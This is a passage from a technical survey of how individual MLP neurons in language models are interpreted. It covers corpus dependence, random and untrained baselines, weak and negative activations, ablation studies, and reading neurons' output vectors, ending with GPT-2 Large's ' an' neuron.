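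They tested for the first two with word counts, using 915 tokens that occurred at least 100 times in every corpus. For each coordinate, they sorted a corpus's sentences by value, divided them into five equal groups, and checked whether the token's count rose at every step or fell at every step. Five counts can be ordered in 120 ways, and two of those orders meet this test, so a token would pass by chance 1.7% of the time.

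Within a single corpus, 23% to 30% of the pairs of coordinate and token passed, but only 1.9% passed in all four corpora. The chance rate of 1.7% is for a single corpus, so it isn't the right baseline for that 1.9%. About 1.6% of the pairs moved in the same direction in all four corpora. Based on the single-corpus rates, we would expect about 0.06% if the corpora were unrelated, so some of these directions are probably global.

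The test is also strict enough to miss real associations, so the true share of global associations is probably higher than 1.9%. For example, if a token occurs 100 times and is really three times as common in the highest group as in the lowest, with even steps between, random variation would put at least one count out of order more than half the time. The token would therefore pass in all four corpora less than 7% of the time.

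The meaning of these associations is less clear. The tokens that passed the test for the most coordinates were the double quotation mark, "can", "is", "are" and "was", and "god" was the only obvious topic word in the top twenty. Raw counts also rise with sentence length, so a coordinate that tracks length in every corpus would pass the test for many common words. Dividing each count by the number of tokens in its group would remove this effect.

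The test uses sentences from the whole range of values, not just the ten highest. It can therefore detect a weak overall association that no top-ten list would show, and it can reject a striking pattern that exists only in the top ten.

### How far the result applies to MLP neurons

Bolukbasi and colleagues analysed one vector per sentence from the last layer and looked only informally at layers 2 and 7. They tested no MLP neurons, and they left token-level vectors and a full analysis of earlier layers to future work. Many later authors still treat the study as evidence about neurons in general. Vijayakumar groups it with studies of feed-forward activations, and Shone and Dunlap list it among the reasons why researchers stopped studying individual neurons.

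Their finding that random directions do as well as coordinates is the part least likely to carry over to MLP neurons. We would expect roughly this result for the vector that a layer passes on, because no elementwise nonlinearity singles out its axes. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) likewise reports that the coordinates of the residual stream were no more interpretable than random directions. MLP neurons do have such a nonlinearity, and Arora and colleagues found that they are as sparse a basis for tracing a model's computations as the features of sparse autoencoders, which we would not expect of arbitrary axes. The comparison is therefore more informative for MLP neurons, since it would be surprising if one did worse than random directions.

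The effect of the corpus is much more likely to carry over, because it requires only that the corpus lack some of the inputs that activate the unit, which can happen with any unit. The Pythia neuron that is active on "return" only in Go code would look like a detector for the word "return" to anyone who ranked tokens only in Go programs. Adding Python programs to the corpus would correct the mistake.

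We should expect readings of later layers to change more often between corpora than readings of early layers. A first-layer neuron that responds to one word piece depends mostly on that token, which is the same in a novel as in a news report, but the reading of a neuron that responds to a topic or a style depends on what else the corpus contains. The BERT study doesn't show how often readings of MLP neurons change, because its figure of 2.5 patterns applies to sentence vectors.

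### Patterns in untrained networks

A random direction in a trained model still reflects what the model has learned, so we need to run the same analysis on a network with random weights to see whether training produced a pattern.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the general case for this baseline. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. The 2025 paper repeats the demonstration with a randomly initialised BERT and 300 sentences from film reviews. Several directions in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual 5% significance level.

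Correcting for multiple tests would remove those correlations. A harder problem is that probes can do well even on an untrained network, which still gives each word its own vector, so a probe can succeed by memorising words. In a further experiment, the researchers trained sentiment probes on each layer of the real BERT-base and of 100 random copies, using 1,000 sentences. Every layer of the real model beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable, though the other layers may still contain the information.

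Top-token lists have a similar weakness. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. They had a language model describe 100 features from each autoencoder, then scored how well each description predicted which tokens activated the feature. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores fell almost to chance when every occurrence of a token received a new random embedding, so the features of the random networks must have relied on token identity.

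Features from the random networks tended to activate on one or a few token types in every layer, while those from the trained model became less tied to single tokens in later layers. The random networks' features also scored relatively badly in smaller models such as Pythia-70M. These are autoencoder features, so the scores do not transfer directly to MLP neurons, but an untrained neuron could plausibly produce a tidy list of tokens too.

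Suppose that a neuron with random weights depends only on the current token, and that its inputs for GPT-2's 50,257 token types follow a normal distribution. The highest type will be about 4.3 standard deviations above the average, and the second about 0.2 lower. Every occurrence of the highest type has the same activation, so a list of the top sixteen occurrences will contain one word sixteen times, exactly like the list of a trained unigram neuron. The two neurons differ further down the ranking, where the random neuron's activation declines gradually over hundreds of unrelated types, while a real detector's activation drops sharply after the word and its variants.

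A clean list of activating tokens is stronger evidence of learning when it includes different words with similar meanings. An untrained network has no obvious reason to respond similarly to "lender" and "creditor" unless it keeps the trained embeddings, as Oba and colleagues' random copy of BERT did.

### Does the choice of text decide the answer?

In October and November 2026, researchers at Goodfire argued that most neurons in modern language models are interpretable after all. Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, if positive and negative activations are considered separately. testingthewaters (2026) replied in the LessWrong essay *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that such results depend on which texts the researchers used. If interpretability is meant to anticipate problems that nobody has yet seen, ordinary text is the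 least demanding test. The essay suggests five harder kinds of text: patterns that the model must learn from the prompt, gibberish, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts and similar documents, and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards.

The essay includes no experiments, but the 2021 study of BERT contains some evidence for the essay's title. Across coordinates and random directions combined, both readers found a pattern in 42 of 46 top-ten lists from Quora and Wikipedia, but in only 5 of 12 from novels. The model and the method were the same, so the kind of text made a large difference to how interpretable the units looked. The difference may be partly due to the readers, who could more easily name the subject of an encyclopaedia article than that of a line of dialogue.

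An obvious answer is to use more text of more kinds. The four corpora from 2021 were each small and narrow, so some of the contradictions between them may have come from gaps that a broad corpus would fill. A larger corpus especially helps with rare inputs. If something that activates a neuron occurs once in 500 million tokens, a corpus of 20 million has about a 4% chance of including it, while one of 10 billion will have about 20 examples. Tigges and colleagues used a corpus of 10 billion tokens for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and could still write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in it. This shows that their descriptions worked on new text and that the corpus did not include the strongest inputs.

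But a mixed corpus can hide a disagreement without resolving it. In the 62% of comparisons where the BERT ranges did not overlap, a joint ranking of the two corpora would take its whole top ten from one of them, and would look more consistent only because it excluded the other. More web text will also contain few of the unusual inputs on the essay's list, some of which people would have to write for the purpose. Larger corpora therefore reduce the problem for ordinary text but do not address the objection about unfamiliar inputs. Scoring the same descriptions separately on each of the five kinds of text would test that objection directly.

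### A procedure for one neuron

Suppose the top tokens of a GPT-2 neuron in news text are names of months. Using only the news corpus, we write down the reading "names of months" and set a threshold for strong activation. We then run the model on other corpora, such as novels, forum posts and encyclopaedia articles, and calculate precision and recall separately for each. We keep the same threshold so that, in a corpus where the neuron activates only weakly, we don't count its highest activations as strong.

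Perhaps recall stays high in every corpus, but precision drops in the novels because the neuron is active on "June 14" and inactive on "last June". In that case, the better reading is "months in full dates". Since we got this reading from the novels, we need to test it on a corpus we haven't used yet.

For the baseline, we draw 100 random directions from the same layer. Each is a set of 3,072 random weights, which we apply to the neurons' activations after scaling them to equal variance so that a few very active neurons do not dominate. The same person or language model describes the top tokens of each direction without knowing which list belongs to the neuron, and we score every description on the second corpus. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a formula that turns the result into a p-value:

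p = (1 + number of baselines that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

Here B is the number of baselines. If two of the 100 random directions match or beat the neuron, p is 3/101, or about 3%. A test with only 20 baselines is still valid, but p can't be lower than 1/21, or 4.8%.

We can repeat this with randomly initialised networks in place of random directions. Heap and colleagues gave their random weights the same mean and variance as the trained ones, which avoids differences that come only from scale. If a neuron does no better than its counterparts in untrained networks, it gives us no evidence that training produced the pattern. A neuron that does no better than random directions may still respond to months, but it is no better a unit than an arbitrary mixture of neurons.

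A 5% cutoff applied to a whole layer of GPT-2 small would let through about 154 of its 3,072 neurons even if none differed from the baseline. Plotting all the neurons' scores beside those of the random directions is more informative because it shows how much the two distributions differ.

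## Looking beyond the strongest activations

A neuron's top tokens can show the same pattern in every corpus and still represent only a small part of its activity. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 8 on each of 100 occurrences of "June" and 1 on each of 10,000 occurrences of other words. Its 100 strongest activations will all be on "June", but "June" accounts for only about 7% of its total activation (800 out of 10,800).

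Whether the other 93% matters depends on how much the model uses it. Researchers disagreed about this in late 2026, mostly based on evidence from models much larger than GPT-2 and BERT. Looking at the weaker activations is easy, though, and some neurons are hard to understand without them.

### Sampling by quantile

The simplest method is to sort all of a neuron's activations, divide them into ranges, and read a random sample from each. According to Gerstner and Schütze, OpenAI's Neuron Viewer does this for GPT-2 small, with ranges such as the top 0.1% and the bottom 50%. We can then check a description of the neuron against each range separately. If "names of months" fits 95% of the examples in the top range, 40% in the next and 2% below that, the description is right about the strongest activations and wrong about most of the others.

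Fixed percentiles suit some neurons better than others. In a corpus of 20 million tokens, the top 0.1% is 20,000 positions. A neuron that is clearly active at one position in 10,000 has only 2,000 such positions, so it would be inactive in nine tenths of the examples in its top range. The alternative is to set the ranges by activation strength, for instance everything above half the neuron's maximum. This adapts to how often the neuron is active, but one unusually large activation can shift every boundary. Cammarata mentions both conventions and is wary of imposing a single standard on all neurons.

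### Neurons that are usually active

The strongest activations are a poor guide to a neuron that is active almost all the time. *Darkness Visible* identifies seven such neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 small, using 512,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. Six of them are active on 81% to 91% of tokens, and the seventh on 79%. The most frequently active, neuron 2928, is active on about 468,000 tokens, so a list of its top sixteen examples would cover about 0.003% of those tokens.

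We learn more from the tokens on which such a neuron is silent. The information in an event, measured in bits, is −log₂ of its probability. Finding neuron 2928 active gives 0.13 bits, while finding it silent gives 3.5. The table shows four of the seven neurons.

| Neuron | Active on | Typical active tokens | Typical silent tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.4% | "and", "but", "also" in mid-clause | clause boundaries |
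| 2460 | 86.0% | "an", "into", "per" | "According" (active on 3.3%) |
| 2361 | 84.1% | "that", "while", "neither" | "There", "United" |
| 2600 | 79.2% | dollar signs, dates, names | "natural" (1.8%), "social" (3.1%) |

Neuron 2460 is active on 86% of all tokens, so most of its activity must be on tokens other than small grammatical words. Someone who saw only "an", "into" and "per" might miss this and describe the neuron as responding to such words. Its inactivity on "According" is much more distinctive than its activity on those words.

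*Darkness Visible* gives each neuron a linguistic label, such as "relational embedding" for 2460, but these labels are only interpretations. "According", "There" and "United" all start with a capital letter, and the first two usually start a sentence, so some of the silences may have more to do with capitals or sentence openings. Checking the lower-case tokens "according" and "there" would help test this. All the text comes from Wikipedia, so the neurons may look different on other text.

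The seven neurons also tend to be inactive on the same tokens. In a sample of 204,800 tokens, all seven were inactive at once on 206, whereas fewer than one such token would be expected if the neurons were independent. Paragraph breaks and rare word fragments made up 27% of the 206. Listing the tokens on which several usually active neurons are inactive at once may therefore be more informative than reading each neuron alone.

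The percentages depend on an unusual definition of "active", which includes any GPT-2 neuron whose activation is above 0.1 or below −0.1. GELU gives values below −0.1 for inputs between about −1.5 and −0.25, so a neuron with a mildly negative input counts as active. If a neuron's inputs followed a standard normal distribution, it would count as active on 76% of tokens, 43% with a positive activation and 33% with a slightly negative one. A rate of 80% is only slightly higher, so it is less remarkable than it sounds.

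Neuron 2928 seems to be positive most of the time, because its average activation is 0.79, compared with 0.28 for standard normal inputs. A threshold of 0.25, which GELU's negative values cannot reach, would show whether the other six are also mostly positive.

Neuron 2123, in the same layer, shows why it helps to plot the whole distribution before choosing a threshold. It is active on 70.9% of tokens by the same rule, but its activations form two groups, one centred near 0.3 and a smaller one above 1.5. A cutoff of 1.0, which falls between the groups, keeps 11.3% of tokens. The neuron responds to word fragments, and complete content words inhibit it. A list of its top activations would show only the smaller group, so a reader would not learn that the neuron is also weakly active on most other tokens.

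### Activations before GELU

After GELU, a neuron that was just short of activating looks much like one that was strongly suppressed. To see what suppresses a neuron, we have to rank tokens by the neuron's value before GELU and read the ones with the lowest values.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines both the highest and lowest inputs to a neuron in a small model trained so that most of its weights are zero. On a corpus of simple stories, the neuron's input averages −2.0. The highest inputs, between 3.5 and 3.9, fall mainly on verbs of speech such as "announced", "whispered" and "said". The lowest, between −7.2 and −6.4, fall mainly on "is" and "are".

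The lowest activations show what the neuron's input weights do, but little about its output. GELU turns an average token's −2 into −0.05 and the −7 for "is" into practically zero, so the two have nearly the same effect on the residual stream. But "is" makes the neuron harder to activate, since anything else at that position would have to overcome an input about five points below average.

### Activation ranges in fine-tuned models

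Between the extremes, different strengths of activation could have different meanings. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, using hidden-state coordinates, which they call neurons. They fine-tuned GPT-2, BERT and a smaller version of BERT to classify texts, and used Llama-3.2-3B without fine-tuning. The datasets included news articles on four subjects, messages expressing different emotions, and encyclopaedia entries in 14 categories.

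For each class of text, such as sports news, they recorded a coordinate's values and found that they roughly followed a bell curve. They then assigned the class a range:

range = μ ± 2.5σ

Here μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the coordinate on texts of that class. If the values are normally distributed, the range contains nearly 99% of them.

For each coordinate, Haider and colleagues measured the overlap between the distributions of every pair of classes. Only some of these comparisons support their summary that the overlap is minimal. The table shows how many had little overlap and how many had a lot.

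| Model and dataset | Overlap below 25% | Overlap above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, encyclopaedia | 86% | 8% |
| BERT, emotions | 56% | 26% |
| BERT, news | 52% | 28% |
| GPT-2, encyclopaedia | 67% | 20% |
| GPT-2, emotions | 22% | 52% |
| GPT-2, news | 23% | 50% |
| Llama, encyclopaedia | 27% | 48% |
| Llama, emotions | 4% | 76% |
| Llama, news | 18% | 56% |

In GPT-2, about half of the comparisons on news and emotions had an overlap above 50%. On every dataset, the classes overlapped most in Llama, the only model without fine-tuning. Training a model to tell classes apart favors separate ranges, so the ranges in GPT-2 and BERT may come partly from the fine-tuning. Repeating the analysis on both models before fine-tuning would show how much it contributes.

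Haider and colleagues next tested whether the ranges are useful for changing the model's output. For each class, they picked the half of the second-to-last layer's coordinates with the largest average absolute values. They set these to zero, either always or only when a value fell within the range for that class. The table gives the loss of accuracy in GPT-2, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Target class, always | Target class, in range | Other classes, always | Other classes, in range |
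|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| Emotions | 73.5 | 73.7 | 10.3 | 4.4 |
| Encyclopaedia | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |

Masking a range did almost as much damage to the target class and much less to the others. Much of this follows from the design, because the range contains nearly all of the target class's values, so the damage to that class should be about the same. The other classes lose only the values that fall within the range. If two classes have averages 2σ apart, the range for one contains 69% of the other's values, and at 3σ it contains 31%.

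The benefit therefore mostly reflects how far apart the classes are. It was largest on the encyclopaedia entries, where GPT-2's classes overlapped least. The measures do not all agree, however. On news, range masking lowered GPT-2's confidence in the other classes by 22 points, while full masking lowered it by 16. Both methods barely changed BERT's accuracy on the other classes, but range masking preserved its confidence better.

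Haider and colleagues also argue that the coordinates are polysemantic, because the same ones rank highly for several classes. In GPT-2, the top 30% of coordinates for positive and negative film reviews overlapped by more than 60%. This is weak evidence, because a coordinate with a value of about 50 on every text would rank highly for both classes without responding to either.

An example from Llama is more relevant to top lists. On coordinate 1525, texts near the average for the science and technology class were about chips and processors. Those near the top of the class's range mixed technology with business, such as subscription plans for wireless internet, and those near the bottom mixed it with sport and other subjects. A list of the highest values would therefore miss the most typical texts, which were in the middle. A language model picked out these themes after seeing the class names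 and each text's position in the range, so a reading done without that information would be more convincing.

The results do not apply directly to MLP neurons. GELU compresses all negative inputs into a narrow band, so activations after GELU cannot follow a bell curve. Ranges for GPT-2's MLP neurons would make more sense if computed before GELU. They would probably also work better in later layers, because Haider and colleagues found that GPT-2's classes started to separate only around layers 5 and 6.

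### Positive and negative activations

A GPT-2 or BERT neuron can add a large multiple of its output vector but can subtract very little, whereas the gated neurons in newer models can do both. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), which studies GPT-2 alongside Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2, gives the formula. For one gated neuron, the activation is

a = σ(g) · u

where g and u are the dot products of the input with the neuron's two sets of weights. The function σ is SiLU in Llama-3.1 and GELU in Gemma-2. SiLU(g) equals g / (1 + e^(−g)), which never falls below about −0.28. This gives four combinations of signs:

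| g | u | Activation | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | positive | unlimited |
| positive | negative | negative | unlimited |
| negative | positive | negative | at most 0.28 · u |
| negative | negative | positive | at most 0.28 · \|u\| |

Gerstner and Schütze keep a separate list for each of the four combinations, because one list for the highest activations and one for the lowest can still mix combinations or leave one out.

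They illustrate this with the "again" neuron in OLMo-7B, whose output vector points towards that word. On 67.7% of tokens, g is positive and u is negative, and the strongest of these activations come mostly before adverbs such as "meanwhile" and "instead". When both are positive, activations reach 3.48, but Gerstner and Schütze found no obvious pattern in them. The link to "again" appears only when both are negative, which happens on 17% of tokens. These activations never exceed 1.58, so a list of the neuron's highest activations would miss them.

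A reader with four lists also has four chances to find a pattern by accident. In the 2021 study of BERT, readers found a pattern in about a third of random lists. At that rate, a reader would find a pattern in at least one of four random lists about 80% of the time. Here, the neuron's output weights had pointed to "again" before anyone read the lists, which makes coincidence much less likely.

The signs can also show which activations to ignore. Shone and Dunlap report that the gate of the Llama neuron that adds "John" is open (g is positive) only when the neuron's activation is negative. Its positive activations therefore all come from a negative g and a negative u, and the 0.28 limit keeps them small unless u is far below zero.

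### How much the weak activations matter

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, but he counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units, called poles. In the same preliminary audits, about 7% of poles had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. If the two poles of a neuron were independent, about 81% of neurons would have one main job on each side. Many of these would have two jobs if each neuron were counted as a single unit.

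The 90% figure also depends on the cutoff for weak activations, as Cammarata acknowledges. For example, a Donald Trump neuron is weakly active on campaign hats and people connected with Trump, and a Titanic neuron on other voyages and steam engines. Lowering the threshold therefore adds related things to each neuron's list, though in Cammarata's experience it seldom makes the list incoherent.

Whether these extra activations reflect the same function is a matter of judgement. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic. But a long enough chain of associations can connect almost any two words, so this kind of explanation needs an independent test. Saved copies of the model from different points in training could provide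 one, because if the explanation is right, the neuron should respond to "diy" before it responds to the full phrase.

In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues measured the importance of weak activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on every token, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. They also report that a neuron has most of its influence when its activation is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

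Such a small effect is plausible even if weak activations are very common. Suppose that 50 neurons have an activation of 3, 1,500 have an activation of 0.1, and all their output vectors have length 1. If these vectors point in unrelated directions, the strong activations add up to a vector of length about √50 × 3 ≈ 21, and the weak ones to a vector of length about √1,500 × 0.1 ≈ 4. If the vectors within each group all pointed the same way, both sums would have length 150. So weak activations matter most when many of the neurons' output vectors point in the same direction.

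A 2.9% rise in loss is modest but not negligible. For a model with a loss of 2.0, it would raise perplexity by about 6%. An average can also hide large losses on a few tokens, such as the one word in a sentence that states a fact.

Tigges and colleagues then tested written descriptions of the neurons. Given a description, a language model could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison because it contains few near misses, such as a passage about a different ship for the Titanic neuron. When activations are rare, precision can also be low even if accuracy is high. If the model misclassified 5% of the activating passages and 5% of the others, and one passage in 100 activated the neuron, only 16% of the passages it picked out would activate the neuron.

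In a harder test, they ablated neurons and replaced their activations with ones simulated from the descriptions, which reversed 73% of the recoverable damage. The test covered only ranges where the neurons were highly active, so it supports the claim that short descriptions can capture strong activations but doesn't show that they capture weak ones.

A separate method also emphasizes strong activations. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but are trained to approximate a whole MLP block. In Gemma 3 4B, many transcoder features matched either the positive or the negative activations of a single neuron. The neuron's activation predicted when the matching feature was active, with a median score of at least 0.977, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

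In one layer, when such a feature was the strongest at a position, its neuron typically ranked about 12th among the layer's 10,240 neurons. When the feature was the 32nd strongest, its neuron typically ranked about 250th. That is still in the top 2.4%, but the activation could be well below the neuron's own highest activations and so absent from its top list.

### The reply from 23 models

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 28 November 2026) reported a similar test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The test fixed the rise in loss at 2.9%, rather than the number of neurons to keep, and measured how many neurons each model needed on each token. The table shows the four families of dense models, which have no separate experts.

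| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons needed fell with model size in every family, for example from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. But the number needed rose, because the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest. A larger model therefore uses a smaller fraction of its neurons on each token, but explaining one prediction requires reading more neurons.

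A fixed percentage limit on the rise in loss is also stricter for a better model. If a small model has a loss of 4.0 and a large one 2.0, a 2.9% rise is 0.116 for the small model and 0.058 for the large one. This may explain part of the increase in the number of neurons, so a fixed absolute rise in loss would be a useful second measure.

inneratom-ai raise a more specific problem with the 92.2% figure. The Qwen model has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. They kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%. Counting the shared expert's neurons as well raises the share to about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% to stay within the same limit.

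The router can also make neurons look more selective than they are. If an expert receives mostly names, its neurons' strongest activations will fall mostly on names, whatever the neurons do. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the strongest activations of expert neurons fell on few distinct tokens, but only among the tokens that the router had sent to that expert. Grouping the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the router depends much less on the token itself.

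None of this tests whether a neuron has a single role, since a model could need 286,000 neurons on each token, each with a simple role, or 1,000 that nobody can describe. The reply is strong evidence that the number of neurons needed grows with model size, but it is not evidence for or against Cammarata's 90% estimate. inneratom-ai plan to test that estimate by labelling neurons.

### Evidence from GPT-2 and BERT

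Of these findings, only those on usually active neurons and activation ranges come from GPT-2 or BERT. The evidence on usually active neurons covers MLP neurons in one layer of GPT-2 small, and the evidence on ranges covers hidden-state coordinates in fine-tuned versions of both models. The 90% estimate, the removal of weak activations and the tests of descriptions all come from newer models. GPT-2 small and BERT-base are also smaller than all 23 models in the reply.

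That smallest model, Gemma 3 270M, is the closest comparison to GPT-2 small because it has almost the same number of MLP neurons, about 37,000. It needed 38% of them on each token. If GPT-2 small behaves similarly, its weaker activations matter much more than Qwen's 7.8% would suggest. But the comparison is rough, because Gemma 3 has gated neurons and different training data.

Running the same test on GPT-2 small would take little compute. At each position, we would keep the strongest activations in each layer, set the others to zero, and increase the number kept until the loss was within 2.9% of the original. For BERT, we would measure the loss on masked tokens. The test is also worth repeating with each removed activation set to its neuron's average instead of zero. Neuron 2928, for example, is active on 91% of tokens, so zero is an unusual value for it, and some of the increase in loss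 from removing its weaker activations could come from the zeros themselves.

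## Checking what the neuron does to the output

The rise in loss after an ablation shows how much a model depends on a neuron's activations, but neither that rise nor a list of top tokens shows what those activations do to the prediction. To find out, we can read the neuron's output vector, which requires only the model's weights, or change the neuron's activation and measure how the prediction changes. Reading the vector is quicker, so it usually comes first, but it only suggests an effect, which we can then test by changing the activation.

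### From output vector to tokens

GPT-2 predicts the next token by giving every token type a score, called a logit, and converting the logits into probabilities. To compute the logits, it applies one last layer normalisation to the final residual stream and takes the dot product of the result with a vector for each token type. These vectors make up the vocabulary matrix, which also supplies the token embeddings at the start.

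Because the residual stream is a sum, we can calculate how much one neuron adds directly to the logit of token t:

contribution = a · (w_out · u_t) / σ

Here u_t is the token's vector with the fixed parts of the normalisation folded in, and σ is the standard deviation of the numbers in the final residual stream. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4, σ is 2, and the dot product is 0.9 for " an" and 0.2 for " a". The neuron then raises the logit of " an" by 1.8 and the logit of " a" by 0.4. The difference of 1.4 multiplies the odds of " an" against " a" by about four.

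Both a and σ are the same for every token, so the order of the tokens depends only on the dot product. Multiplying the output vector by the vocabulary matrix therefore ranks the tokens by how much the neuron raises their logits. Raising every logit by the same amount doesn't change the probabilities, so it makes sense to subtract the average over the vocabulary. The bottom of the list is also worth reading because some neurons mainly lower the probability of certain tokens, like those in GPT-2 medium that suppress years.

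A few odd tokens also rank near the top for many neurons in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers of 5,120 neurons each. A token at the top of one neuron's list is more informative if it isn't at the top of hundreds of others.

### Matching output vectors with the next word

Geva and colleagues tested whether neurons' output vectors fit the text that activates the neurons. They used the same 16-layer Wikipedia model whose top examples they had asked students to read. For each neuron, they checked whether the token that its output vector raises most was the next word in the passage that activated the neuron most.

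Almost no neurons matched in layers 1 to 10. The share of neurons that matched rose from layer 11 and reached 3.5%, or about 140 of a layer's 4,096 neurons. Picking a token at random from the vocabulary of about 270,000 would give a match 0.0004% of the time.

That baseline is too easy to beat because some words are far more common than others. "The" makes up roughly 5% of English text, so if every output vector pointed to "the", about 5% would match. A fairer baseline would pair each neuron's top token with the top passage of another neuron. Common words probably don't explain the whole result, since Geva and colleagues' examples include tokens such as "jail" and "extratropical", but the real advantage over chance must be smaller than the two percentages suggest.

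The test is also strict because it uses one passage per neuron and requires an exact match, so a neuron that raises both "though" and "however" would often fail. When the researchers measured the next word's rank in each neuron's list, instead of requiring it to come first, the rank also improved towards the upper layers.

They then took the 100 output vectors that favoured a single token most strongly, 97 of which were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of these, at least one of the neuron's top 50 passages was followed by the favoured token. One match in 50 is weak evidence, since a word that makes up 1% of text would appear at least once in 50 random positions 39% of the time. The proportion of matching passages is more informative. It was 92% for a neuron that favours "part", 68% for one that favours "each", and 4% for the "jail" neuron.

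Even a neuron with a clear output vector makes only one of many contributions to the layer's output. Between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons were active on a typical passage. In every layer, the token that the whole block raised most was not the top token of any single neuron in at least 68% of cases. For example, if one neuron raises "cat" most and "dog" second, and another raises "horse" most and "dog" second, their sum can raise "dog" most.

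### Early layers and BERT

Output vectors in early layers are hard to read this way because the method treats them as if they went straight to the vocabulary matrix, even though all the later layers can use what an early neuron adds. The neuron's main effect may be to activate a later neuron, and the dot product with the vocabulary doesn't measure that effect. Geva and colleagues suggest that the lower layers may also represent information in a different space from the one the model uses to make predictions.

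In early layers, a neuron's output vector can mislead even when it seems clear. Suppose a first-layer neuron detects "bank" and adds a vector similar to the embedding of "bank". The vector probably gives later layers extra information about the current word. Reading it directly, as a prediction that the next word is "bank", would probably be wrong because "bank" rarely follows "bank".

More recent evidence suggests that part of the problem is the translation into tokens. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers of newer models and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. They read the output vectors with the J-lens. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, describes it as a tool Anthropic introduced in July 2026 to link a neuron's output to words the model might produce. If outputs also keep their meaning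 across GPT-2's layers, its early neurons may be more readable than the simple multiplication suggests, but this would need testing.

BERT needs a different procedure from GPT-2 in every layer, including the last, because its final vector passes through a prediction head before it reaches the vocabulary matrix. The head multiplies the vector by a 768 × 768 matrix, applies GELU and normalises the result. Skipping these steps means comparing the output vector with tokens in the wrong coordinates.

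Because of the GELU, the same output vector can also have different effects in different sentences. Adding 1 to a number in the head changes the result after GELU by only 0.04 if the number was −3, but by 1.11 if it was 1. A BERT neuron therefore has no single list of tokens. A reasonable substitute is to add the output vector to BERT's final vectors for many real sentences, preferably at masked positions, run the head with and without the addition, and average the changes in the logits.

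### The neuron for " an"

A neuron in GPT-2 Large shows how the two checks work together. The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the sound of the following word. GPT-2 predicts one token at a time, so to predict " an" correctly, it needs some information about a word it hasn't predicted yet. In early 2023, researchers looked for the part of the model that makes this prediction.

They first needed a prompt for which the model's top prediction was " an", and this was surprisingly hard to find. They switched from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 Large, but over about 10 million tokens of text, even the larger model had " an" as its top prediction only 1,500 times, although the word occurred 12,000 times. The prompt that worked was "I climbed up the pear tree and picked a pear ...". The model gave " an" a probability of 64%. Without the first sentence, it ranked continuations such as "up" higher.

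The researchers then replaced "apple" with "lemon", which made the model prefer " a". Using activation patching, they copied activations from the apple version into this one, a layer at a time, and measured how far the preference for " an" returned:

recovery = (D_patched − D_lemon) / (D_apple − D_lemon)

D is the logit of " an" minus the logit of " a". If D is 2 for apple and −2 for lemon, and patching raises it from −2 to 0, the recovery is 50%.

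Among the MLP blocks, layers 0 and 31 stood out. Layer 0 is close to the input, where the two prompts differ by one word. In layer 31, the researchers patched each neuron separately. Patching neuron 892 alone recovered 50% of the difference, while patching the whole layer recovered 49%. The other 5,119 neurons therefore had almost no net effect, though some may have favoured " an" and others " a".

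Neuroscope's 20 strongest examples for the neuron fit this result, but the pattern is visible only in the token after each activating token, which is " an".

The researchers also looked beyond the top examples to all 10 million tokens. The share of positions where " an" was the model's top prediction rose with the neuron's activation, though the trend was noisy at lower activations. At the highest activations, " an" was always the top prediction.

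Finally, they found that the neuron's output vector had a far higher dot product with " an" than with almost any other token. Its dot product with " an" was also higher than any other neuron's. This rules out that the neuron works mainly by lowering " a", which would have changed D in the same way. But some other neurons' output vectors also point towards " an", so the model can probably predict the word without neuron 892. The 50% figure comes from a single pair of prompts. Setting the neuron to its average activation in many sentences where " an" is correct would show how often the model depends on it.

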